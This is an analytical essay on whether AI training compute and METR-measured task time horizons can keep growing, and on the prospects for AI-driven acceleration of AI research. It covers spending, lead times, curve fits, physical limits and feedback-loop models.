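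AI capital spending, mostly on chips and data centres, is growing more slowly but from a far higher level. It was approaching \$1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. In June, Epoch AI calculated that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, raise money from investors or use savings to keep expanding.

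Once the leading developers use most of the world's chips, they can keep quadrupling their capacity only if the world's capacity also quadruples. Epoch AI calculates that capital spending would then have to more than double every year, even after allowing for cheaper computing. If spending only doubled each year from \$1 trillion in 2027, it would reach \$8 trillion in 2030 and equal today's entire world output in about 2034. Epoch AI concludes that such rapid growth in spending would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

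### Why larger projects take longer

Growth can slow long before money runs out, because larger projects take longer to finish. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, an essay from September 2025, estimates the time between planning a project and using the result:

| What the developer has to do | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 years |
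| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 0.5 years |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year of delay. A fixed delay would only shift the growth curve later. But the essay argues that investors are unlikely to fund a thousandfold expansion all at once, because any mistake would be enormously expensive. They will instead fund one step, see what it earns, and then decide on the next. If each step takes longer than the last, the growth rate falls.

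A simple version of the calculation gives nearly the same dates as the essay. OpenAI had about \$15 billion worth of computing equipment in 2025, and the stock was growing 2.2-fold a year, or 0.34 tenfold increases a year. At a constant rate it would be worth \$1 trillion after 5.3 years. Now suppose that after $y$ tenfold increases, each further step takes $1 + y$ times as long as it did at the start. The time needed for $L$ tenfold increases is then

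$$t = \frac{1}{0.34}\int_0^L (1 + y)\,dy = \frac{L + L^2/2}{0.34}$$

Going from \$15 billion to \$1 trillion takes 1.82 tenfold increases, so $t$ is about ten years. The stock reaches \$1 trillion at the end of 2035 instead of the end of 2030. Epoch AI's own estimates for these dates are about 2035 and 2030.

The size of the delay is uncertain. The essay's main estimate is a year per tenfold increase, but it gives eight months elsewhere and calls four months plausible. In this calculation, four months would bring the date forward to 2032. The argument also applies to a company's total stock of chips. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI could keep training runs growing fivefold for another year or two by using a larger share of that stock.

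The weakest assumption in the lead-time argument is that investors wait for results, which they mostly didn't do in 2026. OpenAI tripled its planned spending on compute that year, faster than the 2.2-fold trend the argument started from, and had data centres under development at several sites at once. Lead times can also shrink. xAI built the first Colossus in 122 days, though Epoch AI's latest estimate for a gigawatt-scale site is 2.1 years. New chip factories will be harder to speed up, so the argument may become stronger when AI needs many more of them.

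### Growth until 2030 or a slowdown from 2027

Epoch AI has argued since 2024 that technical limits leave room for growth until the end of the decade. Its *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated that by 2030 there would be enough text, images, video and audio to train models with between $6 \times 10^{28}$ and $2 \times 10^{32}$ FLOP. It also examined whether the time data takes to pass through a model could limit growth. Larger models need more sequential operations, but developers can partly compensate by processing more data in parallel.

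*AI in 2030* extended the forecast to investment and electricity. It predicts that public human-written text will run short before 2030, but that other media and AI-generated data can replace it. It projects training runs of about $10^{29}$ FLOP by 2030 and identifies investment as the largest uncertainty. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, exponential growth is feasible until about 2030, but companies may cut spending sharply if their investments don't produce enough revenue.

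These forecasts allow for slower growth than their wording suggests. A run of $10^{29}$ FLOP is 200 times as large as Grok 4's, so reaching it at the start of 2030 requires growth of only 3.2-fold a year. The safety report's main finding is that training compute could grow 125-fold by 2030 without hitting hard limits. Growth of that size takes three years at fivefold a year, or four years from the start of 2026 at 3.3-fold a year. The report also gives a figure of 3,000-fold, but that is what another five years of fivefold growth would produce.

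The case for an earlier slowdown is based on cost. In *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay from 2025, Vladimir Nesov compares the system that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with the one OpenAI planned to have in Abilene, Texas, in 2026. The newer system is about 160 times as powerful, or 3.55-fold growth a year. The cost of such systems was rising 2.35-fold a year, from \$4 billion or \$5 billion in 2024 to about \$25 billion in 2026. At that pace, a system would cost \$140 billion in 2028 and \$770 billion in 2030. Nesov considers the 2028 figure barely plausible and the 2030 figure very unlikely unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success.

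If spending on each new system then stays constant, compute grows only as fast as chips get cheaper, which Nesov estimates at 1.4-fold a year. Training compute would grow 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028 but would not do so again until about 2050. One commenter expected chip production to keep expanding and suggested 1.56-fold a year, which would shorten the wait from 22 years to 17. Others expected Nvidia to cut its large profit margins. Nesov replied that even a 60% lower price would shorten the wait by less than three years.

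Nesov and Epoch AI expect training runs of almost the same size in 2030. Nesov's \$140 billion system could train a model with $5 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP in 2028. Two years of 1.4-fold annual growth would raise that to $9.8 \times 10^{28}$, close to Epoch AI's $10^{29}$. They disagree about how fast training compute will be growing by then, and therefore about its growth in the 2030s.

Much of the evidence from 2026 favours continued growth. The first Colossus held the record in September 2024 with 100,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 now has fifteen times as many, so the record has kept doubling about every seven months. The computing power of Google's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from \$9 billion to \$30 billion in the first quarter alone, and in August Epoch AI judged from the company's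 expansion that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

Other evidence points to a slowdown. GPT-4 took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP by Nesov's estimate, so the largest known run grew 25-fold between March 2023 and July 2025, or about fourfold a year. The planned sites also fall behind the recent trend. The increase from 1.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2026 to Hyperion's 3.7 million in January 2028 implies a doubling time of nearly 11 months, and Nesov's system for 2028 would be four times as large as Hyperion. Companies may announce bigger sites or expand existing ones, but a gigawatt-scale project for early 2028 should already be under way. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI programmes, also suggests growth may be slowing as power, capital and data replace chip supply as the main limits.

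Growth in the total chip supply has already slowed. New computing capacity grew about sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, but it has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown within that period, but they are not statistically significant. They may only reflect a pause between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July.

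## What the argument shows about AI capability

Chips, dollars and gigawatts limit how long training compute can keep growing, and all three are easier to count than an AI's ability to do useful work. The best-known attempt to measure that ability is the time horizon, which METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced in March 2025. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. The time horizons of the best models have grown roughly exponentially since 2019, which raises the question of where the doubling has to stop.

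### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt self-contained tasks that a computer can score. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. Each AI then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to its success rate $p$ on tasks of length $t$:

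$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^\beta}$$

When $t = h$, the success rate is one half, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. The constant $\beta$ sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is $h/4^{1/\beta}$, which is usually several times shorter than $h$.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task would take a person, and the AI usually finishes much faster. An AI with that horizon may not be able to do every two-hour job. METR's tasks have clear instructions and need no knowledge of a particular company or codebase, so the times are closer to those of a new hire than of an experienced employee. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

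METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 revision, uses 228 tasks and gives a doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025, 131 days since 2023 (95% interval 107 to 161) and 89 days since 2024. The choice of tasks affects these figures. With the older set of 170, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days.

### From 16 hours to all the work ever done

In March 2026 METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. If the horizon keeps doubling from 16 hours, the time to reach $H$ hours is the doubling time multiplied by $\log_2(H/16)$.

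A working year is about 2,000 hours, so a 40-year career is about 80,000. The 117 billion people ever born have worked about $3 \times 10^{15}$ hours in total, assuming an average of 25,000 hours each because many died as children. That total is 47 doublings from 16 hours. The last row of the table starts from newer figures. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 METR put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, with a doubling time of 3.6 months.

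| Starting point and doubling time | Years to a working year | Years to a career | Years to all human work so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, 196 days | 3.7 | 6.6 | 25 |
| 16 hours, 131 days | 2.5 | 4.4 | 17 |
| 16 hours, 89 days | 1.7 | 3.0 | 12 |
| 40 hours, 3.6 months | 1.7 | 3.3 | 14 |

A task as long as all the work in history is absurd, so one of the assumptions must be false. The calculation depends on knowing how long a person would take to do the task, and that assumption fails much sooner than the more obvious one, that AI keeps improving at this rate.

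A human trial lasts as long as the task does. If AI's time horizon keeps doubling every 131 days from 16 hours, it will reach about 700 hours in two years. A person working full time needs about 131 days to finish a task of that length, so for longer tasks the horizon would double before the first trial was finished. During a trial lasting one working year, it would grow sevenfold. METR could start the trials long in advance, but nobody can finish a task alone if it takes more than 80,000 hours, roughly a full career. A team could, but its total hours would depend on its size and how well its members worked together, and there are few projects of that size to compare.

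METR counts only coherent tasks that people can't easily split into independent parts, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times rather than one thousand-hour task.

No law of physics prevents a computer from doing work that would take a person an absurdly long time, so these difficulties are not evidence of a limit on the machine. In a long chain of multiplications where each step starts from the previous result, people can't share the work. A person doing one step a minute would need about 200 careers to finish what a processor doing a billion steps a second completes in one second.

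The horizon can become infinite while every physical quantity stays finite. If an AI succeeded at more than half of the tasks of every length, METR's success curve would never fall to 50%, and there would be no finite horizon to report. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a simple model by Ord in which an AI has the same chance of failing in each hour of a task, where hours measure how long the task would take a human. If that chance is $\lambda$ per hour, the success rate on a task of length $t$ is $e^{-\lambda t}$ and the 50% horizon is $\ln 2/\lambda$, so doubling the horizon requires halving the failure rate. A 16-hour horizon corresponds to one failure every 23 hours, and a career-long horizon to one every 115,000 hours. Nobody knows how to make an AI's judgment that reliable, but no known limit prevents it.

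The argument shows that METR cannot keep measuring doublings in human hours for 17 years, but it does not establish a level at which ability must stop growing.

### Why test scores level off

Percentage scores behave differently, because nobody can score more than 100%. The score on a fixed test must flatten even if the horizon keeps doubling. METR's formula shows how. Take tasks of one length $t$, and let the horizon grow as $h = h_0e^{gT}$, where $T$ is the time in years. The success rate is then

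$$p(T) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h_0)^\beta e^{-\beta gT}}$$

The success rate on tasks of one length follows Verhulst's logistic curve, with a growth rate of $\beta g$ and a ceiling of 100%. METR's 50% and 80% horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 imply a $\beta$ of about 0.7. At that value, the success rate climbs from 10% to 90% over nine doublings of the horizon, or 3.2 years at 131 days per doubling. A graph of the success rate would start to flatten at 50%, even though the horizon was still growing at the same rate.

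AI's score on FrontierMath, already 94%, can rise by only six more points, whatever happens to AI's mathematical ability.

### A sigmoid with its midpoint in June 2025

Since the horizon has no built-in ceiling, a flattening would be meaningful. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a preprint from 9 February 2026, Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani argue that METR's data support a plateau about as well as they support exponential growth. They used the 15 models that METR classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Their best-fitting sigmoid had its inflection point on 6 June 2025, so by their estimate the horizon's absolute growth had already begun to slow.

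Such a curve levels off at twice its value at the inflection point. METR estimated at the time that OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and xAI's Grok 4 had a horizon of 109 minutes in July. If the curve passed between these values in June, it levels off at 3.1 to 3.6 hours. In December, METR had already published a higher estimate of 4.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which is not among the 15 models, but that estimate was very uncertain, with an interval from 1.8 to 21 hours.

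The result depends heavily on how one measures the error of the fit. Ge and his co-authors minimised the squared error in the horizon itself. The horizon was 173 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 5.4 minutes for the first GPT-4, so a 10% error is 17 minutes for the newer model and half a minute for the older. Squaring makes the newer model's error count about a thousand times as much. The fit therefore follows the latest models closely, and the early ones barely affect it. METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, which gives equal weight to equal percentage errors.

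The paper reports a mean squared error of 27 for the sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential. The comparison favors the sigmoid, which was fitted to minimize this error and has an extra parameter, whereas METR chose its line by a different criterion. Ge and his co-authors acknowledge the problem with comparing errors across curves fitted in different ways.

METR rejects logistic fits because it has seen no slowdown and because early data give poor estimates of where a logistic curve will level off. In its original paper, which covered models up to March 2025, an exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola.

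### A product of sigmoids

Ge and his co-authors also offer a reason to expect a plateau. They treat capability as a product of technologies that each follow a sigmoid, and prove a theorem about a simple version with $k$ of them:

$$f(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \sigma(x - i\alpha), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here $x$ is time, and the technologies reach their inflection points at $\alpha$, $2\alpha$ and so on up to $k\alpha$, with $\alpha$ at least 2. Long before its inflection point a sigmoid grows like $e^x$, and long afterwards it stays close to 1. Growth rates add when quantities multiply, so the product starts out growing like $e^{kx}$. Each technology that levels off takes about one unit from the growth rate. Between the first and last inflection points,

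$$f(x) \approx \exp\left(-\frac{\alpha}{2}\left(k - \frac{x}{\alpha}\right)^2\right)$$

After the last one, $f$ lies between 1/4 and 1, so at most a fourfold gain remains.

This theorem assumes that all $k$ technologies are present from the start, so the growth rate can only fall. In METR's data, however, growth has sped up, with a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period but 89 days since 2024.

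The paper fits real data with a model in which growth can speed up. The model multiplies a sigmoid for base models by a second factor for reasoning, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024. The estimated inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The paper concludes that exponential growth will end unless there is another breakthrough of similar size.

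They call this a plausible alternative to METR's view and say they did not aim for a rigorous forecast. With so few models, they could not test their curves on data left out of the fit. They also had no direct evidence that the effects of base ability and reasoning multiply, and they did not include other sources of progress, such as better training data.

### Later models and the end of METR's tasks

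Newer models have since provided the missing test. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. By March she thought her software engineering forecasts were much too low.

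| Model | Date | 50% horizon (hours) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (older task set) | November 2025 | 2.9 | 1.4 to 6.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 | 2.8 to 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 | 5.3 to 66 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | 16 or more | 8.5 to 55 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 update | about 40 | not reported |

The bottom of the range for Mythos Preview's horizon is more than twice the single sigmoid's ceiling. Part of the difference comes from METR's new task set, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, but raising the ceiling by 55% gives only 5.6 hours. The ceiling was too low, as early estimates of ceilings tend to be.

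The two-part model did little better. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026. Starting from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and doubling every seven months gives a time horizon of roughly 6.4 hours on that date. Mythos Preview had passed that level in March, so both the model and the old exponential trend were too low.

By then METR was running out of tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, and according to The Decoder, METR therefore gives no precise estimates above that level. People had completed only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so METR had to estimate the length of the others. METR found in a March 2026 research note that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. It also found that leaving out the publicly available tasks cuts Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over 7.

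Errors in the level of the time horizon have a limited effect on forecasts. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the calculation. At 131 days per doubling, a factor of 2.3 shifts the date when AI reaches a given horizon by about five months. An untested bias could be more serious. If METR gave its harder tasks to more capable people, the longest tasks would look shorter than they are, and the doubling time would be wrong.

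On 20 November, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". They include much longer tasks than before and more open-ended ones. The working-week figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from this report.

### Four curves through the same points

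The failure of one sigmoid does not establish that growth is exponential. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, reanalysed METR's results with a method from educational testing, which estimates the ability of each AI and the difficulty of each task together. He tried four shapes for the growth of ability, and all four fitted about equally well. They give very different dates for an AI with a 50% chance of completing long tasks:

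| Growth of the horizon | One month of work | 125 years of work |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Faster than exponential (quadratic) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Levels off | Almost never | Almost never |

Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, as the doomsday equation for population does. The data had almost no effect on the estimated date, so they neither supported the curve nor ruled it out.

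If AI's time horizon has reached 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, it will pass a month of work by the summer of 2027, earlier than the average forecast from any of these curves. That favours faster-than-exponential growth so far, but it is not evidence about where the growth ends.

Doublings may also not be equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AIs to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI depends on how long it takes a human. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but rises faster on either side of that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

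Nobody knows the shape of the relation beyond 30 hours, where the older task set ends. The horizon could rise sharply with little improvement in the AI if the relation is flat there, or stall while the AI kept improving if it is steep. The 47 doublings to all human work therefore don't correspond to a fixed amount of progress.

### What slower compute growth would do

For a limit on capability, a more promising approach is to start from something that does have a limit. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, link the horizon to compute. In their model the horizon $Y$ depends on effective compute, which is training compute $C$ multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms $A$:

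$$Y \propto (AC)^\gamma$$

The estimate of $\gamma$ comes from comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share nearly the same algorithms. $\gamma$ is about 0.45, so ten times as much effective compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long.

Better algorithms also require compute, because researchers have to run experiments to find them. Whitfill and his co-authors assume that this is the main constraint on algorithmic progress. The growth rate of $A$ then settles at a fixed multiple $m$ of the growth rate of experimental compute. If training and experimental compute both grow at rate $g$, the horizon grows at

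$$g_Y = \gamma(1 + m)g$$

If compute growth halves, the growth of the horizon also halves. Including human researchers as a second input makes the fall slightly smaller, about 45%.

The paper then uses OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under these projections, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success it does so seven years late. The delays are longest for the hardest milestones because AI passes the easier ones before the slowdown begins. A one-week horizon comes only two years late in the main calculation, but seven years late if extra compute brings diminishing returns, for which the paper finds weak evidence.

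The same rule can be used to estimate roughly how Nesov's slowdown would affect the horizon. If compute growth fell from fivefold a year to 1.4-fold, the horizon's doubling time would rise from 131 days to about 630. The horizon would then take nearly ten years, instead of two, to grow from a working week to a working year.

However, recent history fits the rule badly. Between March 2023 and July 2025, the largest known training run grew slightly more slowly than its average rate since 2020. Under a proportional rule, the horizon's growth should also have slowed slightly, but it sped up.

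*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, suggests that the horizon was growing faster because developers were expanding reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. Growth had risen from threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold. Reinforcement learning started from a tiny share of developers' compute, so they could increase it much faster than the total. The post predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes a sizeable share. There was no sign of a slowdown by November 2026, since a doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year.

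The rule may therefore hold over long periods but fail whenever developers find a new use for the compute they already have. If so, a limit on compute would slow capability gains less predictably than Whitfill and his co-authors calculate.

### Room left in software and hardware

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates how many more orders of magnitude (factors of ten) effective compute could grow if physical limits were the only constraint.

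| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | 12 | 40 |
| Better chips | 6 | 20 |
| More chips, using energy on Earth | 5 | 17 |
| More chips, using all the Sun's energy | 14 | 47 |

The chip estimate comes from Landauer's limit, assuming each operation erases about ten bits. For production on Earth, Forethought multiplies AI's share of electricity by 100 and the world's energy supply by 3,000.

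The software figure is the largest and the least certain. A human brain performs the equivalent of about $10^{24}$ FLOP while growing up. Forethought assumes that GPT-6 will take $10^{29}$ FLOP to train and will be about as useful per operation as a brain, so AI training would have to become 100,000 times more efficient to match human learning. Forethought then adds 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, because brains get little focused teaching and evolution did not find the best algorithms, and takes the middle of the range.

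Training GPT-6 cannot have taken $10^{29}$ FLOP, since that would have occupied all the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 for about five years. If it took $10^{28}$ FLOP, the gap to the brain shrinks by one order of magnitude, and the total for software falls from 12 orders of magnitude to 11. The larger uncertainty is how far software can surpass the brain, which has not been measured directly.

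Combining these limits with Whitfill's exponent gives a rough ceiling for the horizon. Software, chips and production on Earth leave room for 23 orders of magnitude of growth in all. Raised to the power 0.45, that is a factor of nearly 30 billion, or 35 doublings. The horizon could therefore grow from 16 hours to about $4 \times 10^{11}$ hours, or five million careers. Software alone would take it past 50 careers. These figures are only illustrative, because they extend a relation observed over four orders of magnitude to 23. But the limits on Earth would stop the horizon short of a single career, the point at which a task becomes too long to time with one person, only if the exponent were less than half as large.

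### AI research done by AI

Forethought made these estimates because AI might take over AI research. Better AI would find better algorithms, which would improve AI further without any new chips. Such a feedback loop need not accelerate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of the Xerox 914 photocopier of 1959, which must have saved time for the engineers designing its successors, but the effect of that loop faded almost at once.

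Whether the loop accelerates depends on $r$, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. Ideas get harder to find, so each improvement requires more research than the last. If $r$ is below 1, the extra research that better software provides does not make up for this, and progress slows. If $r$ is above 1, growth becomes hyperbolic, like von Foerster's population curve. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites evidence from several kinds of software and puts the chance of acceleration at about even.

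Tadepalli argues that AI has to become able to do more kinds of research task and also get more work out of each unit of compute on the tasks it can already do. Without the first, research is limited by how fast humans do the remaining tasks, and without the second, a fixed supply of compute has to cover more and more tasks. Progress accelerates by itself only if the return to research exceeds 1 for both kinds of improvement.

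Tadepalli bases the first estimate on METR's finding that the horizon doubles every 131 days. If long research tasks become rarer in a regular way, each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that only humans could do before. The estimated return is 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22. For efficiency, it is 1.07, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of simulated cases, though Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. With a return of 1.07, growth would also accelerate slowly at first, its rate rising by only about 5% each time cumulative research doubled.

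Tadepalli and Whitfill reach different conclusions largely because they make different assumptions about experiments. Whitfill and his co-authors treat compute for experiments as the bottleneck, which rules out a self-sustaining software explosion from the start, while Tadepalli's model omits that bottleneck. The software loop can run on the present stock of chips if AI researchers can make progress by thinking harder about existing experiments, but it will slow when growth in the chip supply slows if every new idea needs a large test run.

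The evidence from inside AI companies is mixed. AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, according to a heavily redacted METR study from November 2026 described in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In Tadepalli's calibration, software accounts for 46% of the horizon's growth, so doubling the pace of software progress would shorten a 131-day doubling time to 90 days. If compute growth stopped completely, the faster software progress could make up for most of the loss, giving a doubling time of 142 days, provided that it did not depend on new chips.

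METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) also found a speed-up in a small experiment. Researchers had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. But a script's speed is easy to measure, and AI does best on tasks with a clear measure of success.

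AI does worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In Tadepalli's model, such gaps limit how much AI can speed up research. If AI can do a share $\alpha$ of research tasks, and no amount of one task makes up for a lack of another, progress can be at most $1/(1 - \alpha)$ times as fast, however much computing the AI has. A twofold speed-up then requires AI to do half of all tasks. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how far tasks can replace one another, the limit when AI does half of them is nearly sixfold.

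Figures from Google and OpenAI suggest that AI is much less capable in everyday research than on METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates derived from METR's chart with data on work inside the two companies. At 80% success, the estimated horizons are 41 times as long as those at Google and 33 times as long as those at OpenAI. Naam also finds that the gap is widening, and that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies. If the gap instead stayed at 41-fold, real work would lag the benchmark by less than two years, assuming that horizons double every 131 days.

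Even if the factor of two at Anthropic is accurate, it could be a one-time gain. If AI makes research twice as fast and the factor stays at two, software progress is faster but no longer accelerating. Self-sustaining acceleration requires the factor to keep rising without more chips or people, and a single measurement cannot show whether it will.
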